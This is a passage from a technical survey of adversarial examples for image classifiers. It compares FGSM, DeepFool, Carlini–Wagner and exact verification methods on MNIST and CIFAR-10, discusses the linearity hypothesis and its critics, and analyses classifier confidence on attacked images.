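Goodfellow and colleagues included the multi-prediction deep Boltzmann machine (MP-DBM) and the ensemble to test two other explanations. The first was that ordinary classifiers fail because they never learn what real inputs look like. The MP-DBM is a generative model, so it learns the distribution of the images as well as their labels. It also classifies digits accurately without a separate classifier on top, so the attack acts on the generative model itself. Its error rate was 97.5%, higher than the maxout network's.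 Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that being generative is not enough, but allowed that some other form of generative training might help.

The second explanation was that each network has its own quirks, which would cancel out in an average. The twelve maxout networks in the ensemble differed in their random starting weights, the units dropped during training and the order of the training images. Averaging them did not help against an attack on the whole ensemble, and helped very little against an attack computed for one member. The error rates for a single network and for the two attacks on the ensemble are within about three percentage points of each other. Goodfellow and colleagues did not report how much the rates varied across repeated training runs, so the differences are too small to rank the three cases reliably.

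### Half the perturbation size, another network

A later attack on a convolutional network succeeded less often, but it used a smaller perturbation, so it isn't good evidence that convolutional networks do better. Jin, Lazarow and Tu (2017), in *Introspective Classification with Convolutional Nets*, attacked an MNIST network with four convolutional layers at ε = 0.125, half the size used for the 89.4% maxout result, which they cited just before their own. They attacked only the digits that their network had classified correctly, and FGSM changed the label of 5,111 of these. The network's test error was 0.77% or 0.87%, depending on the type of output layer, so they attacked about 9,920 digits and the attack succeeded on 51.5% of them.

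This does not show that the convolutional network is more robust than the maxout network. Any perturbation within 0.125 is also within 0.25, so the convolutional network's true adversarial error rate at 0.25 must be at least about 52%, and it could be above or below the maxout network's 89.4%. Showing an effect of architecture requires comparing models attacked at the same ε. The 2014 table includes such comparisons, although FGSM does not work equally well on every kind of model.

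Jin and colleagues made one comparison at equal ε. They trained a second network with the same layers, but had it repeatedly generate synthetic digits during training and learn to tell them from real ones. FGSM at 0.125 changed the label of 2,679 digits for this network, compared with 5,111 for the first. The training procedure alone nearly halved the errors under this attack. A stronger attack might narrow the difference, because FGSM also causes fewer errors when a network's gradients are a worse guide to which perturbations change the label.

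### Units of ε on MNIST and CIFAR-10

An ε of 0.25 on MNIST is a quarter of the pixel range, or about 64 of the 255 steps in an 8-bit image. That is far larger than the changes the linear argument began with, which were too small for the image format to record. The MNIST experiments therefore rely on a separate argument, that the digits are essentially black and white. Goodfellow and colleagues also used an ε of 0.007 on one ImageNet photograph. This is much closer to the original argument, because it matches the smallest step of an 8-bit image on that network's input scale.

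On CIFAR-10, the ε of 0.1 applies to values preprocessed as in the 2013 maxout paper. Global contrast normalisation first rescales each photograph according to its own contrast. ZCA whitening then multiplies it by a matrix that removes the correlations between pixel values, so each of the 3,072 resulting numbers is a mixture of many original ones.

Converting a perturbation $\eta$ of these numbers back to pixels means undoing both steps:

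$$\eta_{\text{pixels}} = s\,W^{-1} \eta$$

Here $W$ is the whitening matrix and $s$ is the contrast factor of the photograph. The factor $s$ differs between photographs, so the same ε allows larger pixel changes in a high-contrast photograph than in a low-contrast one. The matrix has an even larger effect. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, so smooth variations are common and fine-grained ones are rare. Whitening shrinks the smooth variations and amplifies the fine ones, and its inverse does the opposite. A perturbation of size 0.1 therefore becomes a small change in the pixels if it is fine-grained and a large one if it is smooth, so ε = 0.1 does not correspond to any single pixel value.

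Later work on CIFAR-10 mostly uses a limit of 8/255, or 0.031, on pixels scaled from 0 to 1. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) calls this the most common setting. The 2014 attack used ε = 0.1 on preprocessed data, so it was not necessarily three times as large. If the preprocessing had only rescaled the pixels, from a standard deviation of a quarter of the range to the reported 0.5, ε = 0.1 would correspond to 0.05, or about 13/255. But whitening does more than rescale, so this estimate is not reliable. A fair comparison would treat the preprocessing as the first layer of the network and run the attack again on the raw pixels.

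The error rates are no easier to compare. An ordinary network that Salvatore and colleagues examined classified 94.78% of the unaltered CIFAR-10 test images correctly and had a robust accuracy of 0% at 8/255. Comparing this with the 87.15% error rate of 2014 doesn't establish that networks became more fragile as they became more accurate, because the 0% comes from AutoAttack, a combination of several strong attacks, and the two results also differ in network and in the meaning of ε.

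### What the sweep over ε supports

Goodfellow and colleagues treated the success of FGSM as evidence that networks are too linear. To support this, they plotted the ten logits of a maxout network against ε for an image of a 4, and the curves consist of straight pieces.

The straight pieces alone are weak evidence, because maxout units make the logits piecewise linear along any line through the space of images. Their length is more informative, since they are long enough to be obvious on a plot that runs from the correct label to far beyond it. Over such distances a single gradient can remain a useful guide, as FGSM requires. This evidence still comes from a single image, on the kind of network most likely to show the pattern.

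Newer measurements on other networks support the claim that adversarial examples fill broad regions. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) studied two residual networks on 100 CIFAR-10 test images. For each image, they searched for the nearest point on the decision boundary, then for the nearest one in a direction perpendicular to the first, and continued this way for up to 50 directions. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly. The boundary was usually still close when they sampled random directions between the ones they had found, so adversarial examples on these networks are not isolated points. But a boundary can be close in many directions without the network being linear, so the result supports the claim that the regions are broad more than the claim that linearity causes them.

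### Objections to the linear explanation

Tanay and Griffin disputed the role of dimension in the argument. The shift $w^\top \eta$ grows with the number of pixels, but so does the activation $w^\top x$, so their ratio stays constant provided that the weights and pixels keep the same distributions. To test this, they enlarged the MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels, which multiplies the number of inputs by 51, and trained a linear support vector machine at each size. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. Causing 99% of the test digits to be misclassified required an L2 distance of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Dividing by 28 and 200 gives root-mean-square changes of 0.16 and 0.155 per pixel, so the larger images were hardly more fragile.

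The result is a good reason not to use $\epsilon m n$ to predict fragility. In the exact case, the label changes when $\epsilon \|w\|_1$ exceeds the margin, and $n$ can affect both quantities. However, enlarging an image adds pixels that mostly repeat their neighbours, so the evidence for the correct class grows along with the adversarial shift. The test therefore does not rule out that dimension matters when the added pixels contain new detail.

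Goodfellow and colleagues had also claimed that linear behaviour in high-dimensional spaces is sufficient to cause adversarial examples. Tanay and Griffin built a counterexample from images of 100 by 100 pixels. The left half of each image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier trained on 5,000 images of each class separated the classes perfectly, with weights near 0 on the left and near 1 on the right. Changing its output requires turning the right half grey and then to the opposite shade, at which point a person would change the label too. With weights of exactly 0 and 1, FGSM at ε = 0.25 would cause no errors, even though each image has 10,000 pixels.

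The accuracy a network loses under FGSM depends on the size of its margins as well as on how linear it is. The black-and-white classifier is perfectly linear and would lose no accuracy at ε = 0.25, while the equally linear classifier of 3s and 7s lost nearly all of its accuracy. This matters for *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026), which uses the loss to measure how linear a network is and counts a larger loss as more linear behaviour.

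Linear models may not show the same phenomenon as deep networks. Tanay and Griffin note that the perturbations for linear MNIST models are visible and made of broad, smooth shapes, while those for a deep ImageNet network are invisible to a person and look like fine noise. They propose that adversarial examples arise when the decision boundary lies close to the images because it has tilted along directions in which the training images hardly vary. Such a tilt barely reduces accuracy on ordinary images. In their linear experiments, stronger regularisation reduced the tilt, which fits the larger distortions that Szegedy and colleagues found with heavier weight decay.

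Salvatore and colleagues raise a different problem, which is that attacks with many steps succeed more often than attacks with one. If the loss were linear within the permitted range, one FGSM step would be the best possible attack, and recomputing the gradient would gain nothing. Since repeated steps do help, the loss must curve within that range. This result is still compatible with a moderate version of the hypothesis, in which the loss is close enough to linear for one step to succeed on most images but curved enough for several steps to do better.

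Paiton and colleagues found that adversarial training, which teaches a network to classify adversarial examples correctly, makes the decision boundary flatter. This counts against a loose reading of the linearity hypothesis, that networks are vulnerable because they are "too linear", which might lead one to expect more curved boundaries in more robust networks. It counts less against the original calculation, which concerns how fast the logits change as an image moves towards the boundary rather than the boundary's shape. A network can have a flat boundary that lies far from its images.

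Researchers have not agreed on a replacement. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, attribute much of adversarial vulnerability to superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features interfere with each other. In small artificial models, they could change robustness by changing superposition, and superposition by changing robustness. In a larger residual network, they showed only that adversarial training changed superposition. They did not test the more important causal direction at that scale, which is whether changing superposition changes robustness.

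Salvatore and colleagues look at the set of all inputs that a network gives a particular label with more than 90% confidence. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, this set extends through about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class by the same measure. A set that large would pass close to almost any image. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional sets had higher robust accuracy. This is a correlation, and training for robustness could itself shrink the sets.

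## How the choice of attack changes the measurement

In *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (2016), Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues tried three attacks on one LeNet, all with the same limit on the change to each pixel. FGSM changed the label of one of the 10,000 MNIST test images, the L-BFGS attack changed about 130, and their own method changed about 715. A test using only FGSM would have made the network look almost perfectly robust.

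### DeepFool

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues designed DeepFool to estimate the smallest L2 perturbation much faster than L-BFGS does. The idea is easiest to see with two classes, where the label depends only on the sign of a score $f(x)$. If the score is linear, $f(x) = w^\top x + b$, the boundary between the classes is a hyperplane, and the shortest way to it runs straight along $w$:

$$r = -\frac{f(x)}{\|w\|_2^2}\, w$$

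For a linear classifier with score $f$ and weights $w$, the smallest perturbation that moves an image $x$ to the decision boundary has length $|f(x)| / \|w\|_2$. A network's score is not linear, so DeepFool replaces it with its linear approximation at the current image, moves to the nearest point where that approximation is zero, and repeats from there. Newton's method for finding the root of an equation works the same way.

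With ten classes, each of the nine other classes has its own boundary with the predicted class $\hat{k}$. DeepFool estimates the distance to each boundary with the formula for softmax regression, using the gradients of the outputs $f_k$ in place of the weight vectors:

$$d_k = \frac{|f_k(x_i) - f_{\hat{k}}(x_i)|}{\|\nabla f_k(x_i) - \nabla f_{\hat{k}}(x_i)\|_2}$$

where $x_i$ is the image after $i$ steps. The attack then works like this:

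1. Compute the outputs and their gradients at the current image.
2. Estimate $d_k$ for every class except the one the network originally predicted.
3. Move the image by the smallest $d_k$, in the direction of the gradient difference for that class.
4. Stop if the label has changed, and otherwise repeat from the new position.
5. Multiply the total perturbation by 1.02, because the search often ends exactly on the boundary.

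DeepFool moves an input towards the class with the nearest boundary, which may not be the class with the second-highest output. Suppose a network labels a digit as 4, and its outputs for 9 and 7 are lower than its output for 4 by 3 and 4 respectively. If the corresponding gradient differences have lengths 1 and 2, the distances to the boundaries are 3/1 = 3 and 4/2 = 2, so DeepFool moves the digit towards 7.

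DeepFool usually needed fewer than three steps. On LeNet it took 110 milliseconds per MNIST digit, compared with more than 4 seconds for L-BFGS. It always takes the step that looks best at the moment, so it may miss a shorter perturbation, and its distances are still only upper bounds on the smallest one. Unlike L-BFGS, the published algorithm doesn't keep pixels within the valid range, which gives DeepFool a slight advantage when comparing distances.

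The L∞ version of DeepFool moves every pixel by the same amount, in the direction given by the sign of the gradient difference. This is similar to FGSM, but DeepFool also selects the target class, calculates the step size, and recalculates both if the first step doesn't change the predicted class.

### Relative robustness under three attacks

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues summarised each network by the mean length of the perturbation relative to the image, over a test set $\mathcal{D}$:

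$$\hat{\rho}_{\text{adv}} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|} \sum_{x \in \mathcal{D}} \frac{\|\hat{r}(x)\|_2}{\|x\|_2}$$

A relative robustness of 0.20 means the perturbation is on average a fifth as long as the image. The L∞ version divides the largest pixel change by the largest pixel value.

| Network | DeepFool, L2 | L-BFGS, L2 | FGSM, L2 | DeepFool, L∞ | FGSM, L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.20 | 0.25 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
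| 500-150-10, MNIST | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Network-in-network, CIFAR-10 | 0.023 | 0.024 | 0.12 | 0.008 | 0.024 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.030 | 0.039 | 0.13 | 0.015 | 0.028 |

FGSM changes LeNet's label on an MNIST image with a perturbation whose norm equals the image's, while DeepFool does so with one a fifth as large. Each figure is an upper bound on the smallest perturbation that changes the label, so the lowest is the closest to the true value.

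The FGSM figures are so high partly because Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues chose one perturbation size per network, the smallest at which the network misclassified 90% of the images. The easiest images therefore received the same size of perturbation as the hard ones, while DeepFool stopped separately for each image. They needed some rule like this because on some datasets no size made FGSM succeed on every image. The gap is also smaller in L∞ distance, which suits FGSM best. There the FGSM figures are 1.9 to 3 times the DeepFool ones, compared with 3.5 to 5 times in L2.

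The choice of attack also affects comparisons between networks. On CIFAR-10, LeNet appears 63% more robust than network-in-network under L-BFGS, 30% more under DeepFool and 8% more under FGSM. LeNet ranks higher under all three attacks, but the ranking of two networks closer in robustness could easily depend on the attack.

### Adversarial frequency and severity

Bastani and colleagues reported two numbers for each network instead of an average over all images. Let $\rho(f, x)$ be the L∞ distance from image $x$ to the nearest image that the network $f$ labels differently. The adversarial frequency is the share of images for which this distance is at most ε:

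$$\phi(f, \epsilon) = \Pr_x\left[\rho(f, x) \le \epsilon\right]$$

The adversarial severity is the average distance among those images only:

$$\mu(f, \epsilon) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\rho(f, x) \mid \rho(f, x) \le \epsilon\right]$$

A lower severity is worse, despite the name, because smaller changes to the input are enough to alter the network's answer. Frequency is close to the adversarial error rate, except that it counts changes from the network's original answer, whether or not that answer was correct.

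To estimate $\rho$, Bastani and colleagues used the fact that a ReLU network is made of linear pieces. Once one fixes which units are on and which are off, meaning that they output zero, the logits are linear functions of the pixels. The method takes these steps:

1. Run the network on the image and record which units are on and which are off.
2. Restrict the search to images that produce the same pattern. These form a convex region with flat sides.
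3. Require the label that was second most probable for the original image to have the highest logit.
4. Within the region, find the image that meets this requirement with the smallest L∞ change.

The last step is a linear program, which standard software solves exactly. Bastani and colleagues began with only some of the constraints and added others when a solution violated them. This cut the time per MNIST image from more than two minutes to about 1.5 seconds.

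The answer is exact only within the region and for that one target label. The nearest adversarial example may lie outside the region or have another label, so this method also overestimates distance and underestimates frequency.

| Network | Attack | Accuracy | Frequency at ε = 20/255 | Severity (levels out of 255) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | FGSM | 99.08% | 0.01% | – |
| LeNet, MNIST | L-BFGS | 99.08% | 1.32% | 11.9 |
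| LeNet, MNIST | Linear program | 99.08% | 7.15% | 12.4 |
| Network-in-network, CIFAR-10 | Linear program | 91.31% | 61.5% | 2.82 |

FGSM cannot measure severity, because it moves every image by the full ε. One success in 10,000 seems too few even for FGSM. The linear program found adversarial examples for about 715 images at an average distance of 12.4 levels, so a step of 20 levels in roughly the right direction should have changed more than one of those labels. There may have been a problem with how the attack was run.

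The comparison with L-BFGS may also be a little unfair. Bastani and colleagues describe L-BFGS as penalising the largest pixel change, whereas Szegedy and colleagues posed their problem in L2 distance. If the software Bastani and colleagues used also minimised L2 distance, they scored L-BFGS on a distance it did not minimise. They also counted an L-BFGS result only if the new label's logit exceeded every other logit by at least 0.15, so that rounding the pixels to whole levels would rarely change the label back.

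For network-in-network, 61.5% is probably far too low. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained a network of the same design, and FGSM caused a 90% error rate on it at a relative L∞ size of 0.024. That is at most about 6 levels out of 255, while Bastani and colleagues allowed 20. The two networks were trained differently, but that hardly explains why a weak attack succeeded so much more often with a third of the perturbation size. A more likely reason is that network-in-network has 23 layers and many more units than LeNet, so the regions with a fixed on-off pattern are smaller. The low severity fits this explanation, since the linear program would find only adversarial examples close enough to lie in the same region as the original image.

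### Perturbation size, attack and architecture

The 7.15% frequency on LeNet is far below the 89.4% error rate that Goodfellow and colleagues measured on a maxout network, but the two measurements differ in perturbation size, attack and architecture. Results from other MNIST networks help to separate these effects.

| Network | ε (pixels from 0 to 1) | Attack | Share of images affected | Source |
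|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 0.078 | FGSM | 0.01% | Bastani and colleagues |
| LeNet | 0.078 | L-BFGS | 1.32% | Bastani and colleagues |
| LeNet | 0.078 | Linear program | 7.15% | Bastani and colleagues |
| 500-150-10 | about 0.11 | FGSM | 90% | Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues |
| Convolutional network | 0.125 | FGSM | 51.5% | Jin and colleagues |
| Maxout network | 0.25 | FGSM | 89.4% | Goodfellow and colleagues |
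| LeNet | about 0.26 | FGSM | 90% | Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues |

The two approximate sizes are relative L∞ figures, which nearly equal ε on MNIST because the brightest pixel of most digits is close to 1.

With the same network and ε fixed at 0.078, changing the attack raised the share from 0.01% to 7.15%. With FGSM on a LeNet, raising ε from 0.078 to about 0.26 increased the share from 0.01% to 90%. The two LeNets were not identical, but differences in training are unlikely to explain a change that large.

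Architecture matters more at small perturbation sizes than near 0.25, where FGSM produced almost the same error rate on the maxout network and on LeNet. FGSM reached a 90% error rate on the fully connected network at about 0.11, while the convolutional network of Jin and colleagues kept nearly half of its correct labels at 0.125.

Most of the gap between 89.4% and 7.15% therefore probably comes from ε, which is 3.2 times as large in the 2014 test. The higher rate comes from the weaker attack, so a stronger attack on the maxout network could only have widened the gap. Dividing the gap among its causes more precisely would require running the linear program on that network.

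### The Carlini–Wagner attacks

In August 2016, Carlini and Wagner published an attack for each of the L0, L2 and L∞ distances. The L2 attack keeps the basic plan of L-BFGS. For a target label $t$, they write the problem as

$$\min_\delta \; \|\delta\|_2^2 + c\, f(x + \delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x + \delta \in [0,1]^n$$

and then tested different choices for each part. Their preferred objective uses the logits $Z$:

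$$f(x') = \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; 0\right)$$

This loss is the amount by which the target class's logit falls below the highest other logit, and it is zero once the target's logit is at least as high. A variant continues until the target's logit exceeds the others by a chosen margin, which produces adversarial examples that the model classifies as the target with higher confidence.

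"Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks" (2016) compared seven attack objectives on 1,000 MNIST cases. With random target labels, the logit objective succeeded every time at a mean L2 distance of 3.47. Cross-entropy, the usual choice until then, also always succeeded but needed a mean distance of 4.35, about a quarter more. Three objectives built directly on the probabilities succeeded in only 44% to 55% of cases.

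Carlini and Wagner attribute the failures to how the target's probability changes between an image and its adversarial example. They found that the target's logit rises almost in a straight line, so its probability follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at first and then steep. An objective based on the probability has almost no slope near the original image, so the search moves only if $c$ is very large. For one such objective, the average $c$ was about a million. Once the image reaches the steep part, the same $c$ makes the objective far outweigh the distance term, and the attack overshoots.

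They apply the same explanation to cross-entropy, but it fits less well. The logarithm of a tiny probability still has a steep slope, so cross-entropy gives a clear direction from the start. Its weakness is more likely that it keeps falling after the target label has become the most probable, so minimizing it favors extra confidence over a shorter perturbation. The logit objective is zero by then, so the attack only has to shorten the perturbation.

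To keep pixels between 0 and 1, Carlini and Wagner search over a new variable $w$ and set

$$x + \delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tanh(w) + 1\right)$$

Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, every $w$ gives a valid image, and any general-purpose optimiser can do the search. With the logit objective, clipping the pixels after each step worked about as well.

In this attack, the constant $c$ multiplies the objective, so the attack uses binary search to look for the smallest value of $c$ that succeeds. The comparison of objectives used 20 rounds of this search, with 10,000 optimisation steps each. The final attack also restarts from several random points near the image to avoid getting stuck in a poor solution, and it rounds the result to the 256 levels of an image file before counting a success.

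In the L∞ attack, penalising only the largest pixel change made the search oscillate, because reducing one change left another as the largest. The attack instead penalises every change above a threshold and lowers the threshold by a tenth after each success. The L0 attack runs the L2 attack repeatedly, each time freezing the pixel that contributes least, until it can no longer find an adversarial example.

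Carlini and Wagner ran these attacks against undefended networks, using the first 1,000 test images of each dataset. For each image, they recorded the results of targeting the easiest of the nine wrong labels, a random one and the hardest.

| Attack and distance | MNIST, easiest | MNIST, random | MNIST, hardest | CIFAR-10, easiest | CIFAR-10, random | CIFAR-10, hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
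| Carlini–Wagner, L2 | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| DeepFool, L2 | 2.11 | – | – | 0.85 | – | – |
| Carlini–Wagner, L∞ | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.0092 | 0.013 | 0.019 |
| Repeated FGSM steps, L∞ | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.0078 | 0.014 | 0.023 |
| FGSM, L∞ | 0.22 | 0.26 (42%) | – (0%) | 0.015 (99%) | 0.029 (51%) | 0.34 (1%) |
| Carlini–Wagner, L0 | 8.5 | 16 | 33 | 5.9 | 13 | 24 |

Percentages are success rates, and attacks listed without a percentage succeeded on all images. The FGSM means include only successful attacks, so the 0.26 for random labels on MNIST covers the easiest 42% of cases and makes FGSM look better at producing a chosen label than it is.

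DeepFool, the most accurate attack of 2015, needed perturbations 55% longer than the new attack on MNIST and five times as long on CIFAR-10. Part of the CIFAR-10 gap may come from photographs that the network already misclassifies, which count as zeros in the easiest case. Leaving them out would raise the new attack's average from 0.17 to about 0.21, still only a quarter of the DeepFool figure. The comparison also used a reimplementation of DeepFool, so the original code might have done better.

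In Carlini and Wagner's table, their attacks found closer adversarial examples than earlier ones in every comparison but one, although they claim no exceptions. For the easiest label on CIFAR-10, repeated FGSM steps reached a distance of 0.0078, compared with 0.0092 for the new attack. Single-step FGSM also looks better here than in the DeepFool comparison, because Carlini and Wagner searched for the smallest successful ε for each image. On MNIST, its distance was 1.7 times that of the best attack, compared with 2.6 times in the earlier L∞ results for LeNet.

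### MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks compared

Both groups found much smaller distances on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, but the size of the difference depends on the unit.

| Measurement | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, DeepFool, relative L2 | 0.20 | 0.030 | 6.7 |
| LeNet, DeepFool, relative L∞ | 0.10 | 0.015 | 6.7 |
| Carlini–Wagner, random label, L2 | 1.76 | 0.33 | 5.3 |
| The same, root-mean-square per pixel value | 0.063 | 0.0060 | 10.6 |
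| Carlini–Wagner, random label, L∞ | 0.16 | 0.013 | 12 |

LeNet's relative robustness is about seven times lower on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. This measure divides the size of the perturbation by the size of the image. If the pixels run from 0 to 1, a uniformly mid-grey CIFAR-10 image has an L2 norm of about 28, while a digit with 100 fully inked pixels has a norm of 10, so the same perturbation counts for almost three times as much on the digit. The relative L∞ figures also differ by a factor of about seven, and they are less affected by this difference in image size because both digits and photographs usually contain at least one bright pixel.

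For the Carlini–Wagner attack, dividing the L2 distances by the square root of the number of pixel values doubles the ratio, because a CIFAR-10 image has about four times as many values. None of these ratios isolates the effect of the dataset, because the networks also differ. The LeNet for MNIST has two layers and the one for CIFAR-10 has three. Carlini and Wagner's two networks have the same sequence of layers, but the CIFAR-10 network is wider and overfits, with 98% accuracy on its training images and 80% on new ones. Carlini and Wagner warn that one cannot directly compare results between models. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) avoids this problem by comparing a new attack with older ones on the same two networks.

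The more accurate network is not always the more robust one. On MNIST, the more accurate LeNet has a relative robustness of 0.20, against 0.11 for the fully connected network. On CIFAR-10, network-in-network makes about half as many test errors as LeNet but has a lower relative robustness, 0.023 against 0.030. Two networks per dataset are too few to establish a general rule. In later experiments on residual networks, Paiton and colleagues found that the training method affects the distance to the decision boundary much more than architecture or test accuracy does.

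### How close the attacks come to the true minimum

For a very small network, software can find the minimum distance from an image to an adversarial example. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) used Reluplex, a program that takes an image and a distance and either returns an adversarial example within that distance or proves that none exists. They ran it repeatedly in a binary search to find the minimum to within 0.001.

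Such a proof has to cover every on-off pattern of the ReLU units, while the linear program of Bastani and colleagues covered only one. A network with 72 units has up to $2^{72}$ patterns. Reluplex does not check them one at a time, but its running time still grows very quickly with the size of the network. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has an adversarial example within a given distance is NP-complete, so probably no method solves every case quickly.

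Carlini and colleagues trained an MNIST network with only 72 hidden units and 97% accuracy. For each of ten images and each of its nine wrong labels, they ran the Carlini–Wagner attack in L∞ distance, then used Reluplex to search for a closer adversarial example. Reluplex finished in 38 of the 90 cases. In those cases, the attack's mean distance was 0.042 and the mean true minimum was 0.038. The average improvement per case was about 12%.

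The attack was much less accurate on some images. In many cases the true minimum was 30% or 40% lower than the attack's result, because the search had started in the wrong direction and settled on a worse solution. Starting with a small step towards the true minimum led the attack to it, but random starting steps did not help much. When the gap was large for one target label, it was often large for the same image's other target labels too, so trying all nine labels does not reliably correct the error.

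The 38 completed cases are also atypical. The attack's mean distance was 0.063 over all 90 cases, so it averaged about 0.078 in those where Reluplex ran out of time. The 12% figure therefore describes images that were unusually close to a boundary, and the error on the others is unknown.

Combining attacks gives an estimate closer to the exact distance. Marro and Lombardi's pool of seven attacks overestimated that distance by only 2% to 5% on average on small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. The pool's distances also tracked the exact ones almost perfectly across images, so the remaining error would rarely change which of two images counts as more fragile.

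Exact methods can also determine an error rate at a fixed ε, which only requires knowing whether each image has an adversarial example within ε. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) reports this for two networks trained to be robust. For every test image, the method found either an adversarial example or a proof that none existed within ε. The early exact tools were too slow for the ordinary convolutional networks attacked in 2015 and 2016. Carlini and colleagues put the limit at a few hundred units, so their 12% cannot be used to correct the distances measured on those larger networks.

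## Confidence in wrong answers

An error rate counts a mistake the same way whether the model was nearly certain or close to guessing. This difference in confidence matters when a system can decline to answer. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, suggest that a self-driving car could turn to other sensors when its classifier is unsure, and a medical diagnosis system could ask a doctor. Researchers call this selective classification. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) describes its traditional form, in which the system accepts an answer if the model's confidence is above a threshold and abstains otherwise.

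If a model always had low confidence when an attack made it wrong, rejecting predictions below a confidence threshold would turn its errors into abstentions. Goodfellow and colleagues reported the average confidence on mistakes alongside their FGSM error rates, and this average gives a first indication of whether such a threshold would work.

### What the average hides

Let $M$ be the set of attacked images that the model misclassifies, and let $p_k(x')$ be the probability it gives class $k$ for the attacked image $x'$. The average confidence on mistakes is

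$$\bar{p} = \frac{1}{|M|} \sum_{x' \in M} \max_k p_k(x')$$

The average confidence covers only the images the model gets wrong, so a model with ten mistakes can have the same average as one with ten thousand.

The average also doesn't show how the confidences are spread. An average of 79.3% could mean that every mistake has a confidence of about 79%, or that 70% of the mistakes have a confidence of 99.9% and the rest about 31%. Rejecting predictions with a confidence below 90% would remove every mistake in the first case but only 30% of them in the second. The confidences can vary less when the average is near 100%. Since no confidence exceeds 100%, an average of 97.6% means that at least 76% of the mistakes have a confidence above 90%.

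The average also doesn't show how confident the model is on ordinary images, and a threshold is useful only if it accepts most of those. A well-calibrated model is right about 90% of the time when it is 90% confident, but many networks are more confident than their accuracy justifies. On ordinary test images, Hein and colleagues measured a mean confidence of 99.1% for an MNIST LeNet and 94.9% for a CIFAR-10 residual network. *ADS-C* (2026) reports a median above 99.999% for another CIFAR-10 residual network. For networks trained to be robust, Salvatore and colleagues put typical confidence at only 60% to 70% on correctly classified CIFAR-10 images. Confidence of 80% in a wrong answer would therefore be low for an ordinary network but unusually high for a robust one.

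### The FGSM figures of 2014

| Model | Dataset | ε | Average confidence on mistakes | Average confidence on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression | MNIST | 0.25 | 79.3% | – |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 97.6% | – |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 96.6% | – |
| RBF network | MNIST | 0.25 | 1.2% | 60.6% |

The maxout network misclassified 89.4% of the attacked digits. Its average confidence implies that at least 68% of all attacked digits received a wrong label with more than 90% confidence. Rejecting predictions with confidence of 90% or less would therefore have caught less than a quarter of the mistakes. Softmax regression's average confidence is too low to establish a minimum share of digits mislabeled with more than 90% confidence.

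The CIFAR-10 figure may measure something slightly different. Goodfellow and colleagues describe it as the average probability "assigned to the incorrect labels", which could mean the top wrong label or all nine wrong labels together. If it means all nine, the confidence in the predicted label would be lower than 96.6%.

The RBF figure is on a different scale from the other three. A softmax over ten classes always gives its top class at least 10%, so an average of 1.2% must come from ten separate outputs that need not add up to 100%. Such a model can give every class a low score. Dividing the RBF outputs by their sum would remove this ability. If the highest output were 1.2% and the other nine were 0.1% each, the model's confidence would become 57%.

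### Why linear scores grow and RBF scores shrink

Softmax turns a modest lead in the logits into near certainty. Suppose one of ten logits is 6 higher than the other nine, which are equal. The confidence is

$$\frac{e^6}{e^6 + 9} = \frac{403}{412} = 97.8\%$$

If one of ten classes has a logit 4 higher than the other nine, which are tied, softmax gives it a probability of 85.8%. A lead of 8 gives 99.7%. In a linear model, the lead of one class over another changes in proportion to the distance the input moves, so a long enough step in almost any direction produces a large lead for some class.

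Hein and colleagues proved a version of this for ReLU networks. Such a network has only finitely many linear regions. If one multiplies an input $x$ by a growing number $\alpha$, the result eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From then on the logits are

$$f(\alpha x) = \alpha V x + a$$

where $V$ and $a$ are fixed. Unless two classes have identical rows in $V$, one class pulls ahead of all the others for almost every $x$, and its confidence tends to 100%. The proof needs only linear pieces, so it applies to maxout networks too.

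Pixels have a valid range, so images cannot be scaled up without limit and the theorem doesn't directly cover them. Hein and colleagues therefore tested it on uniform random noise. To reach 99.9% confidence, they had to multiply the noise by a median of 1.5 for the MNIST network and 8.1 for the CIFAR-10 network. After they clipped the pixels back to the valid range, confidence was still above 95% for 98.7% of the MNIST inputs and 99.9% of the CIFAR-10 inputs.

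An RBF score behaves in the opposite way. Goodfellow and colleagues give the probability that a class is present as

$$p(y = 1 \mid x) = \exp\left((x - \mu)^\top \beta\, (x - \mu)\right)$$

where $\mu$ is the stored centre. The matrix $\beta$ must be negative definite, so that the exponent is zero at the centre and falls with the square of the distance. For a single unit, the drop from 60.6% to 1.2% corresponds to a distance only about three times as large. Hein and colleagues proved a matching result for RBF networks with a softmax on top. Far from all the training images, every score is close to zero, the logits are nearly equal, and each of the ten classes gets about 10%.

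### Where the attack stops

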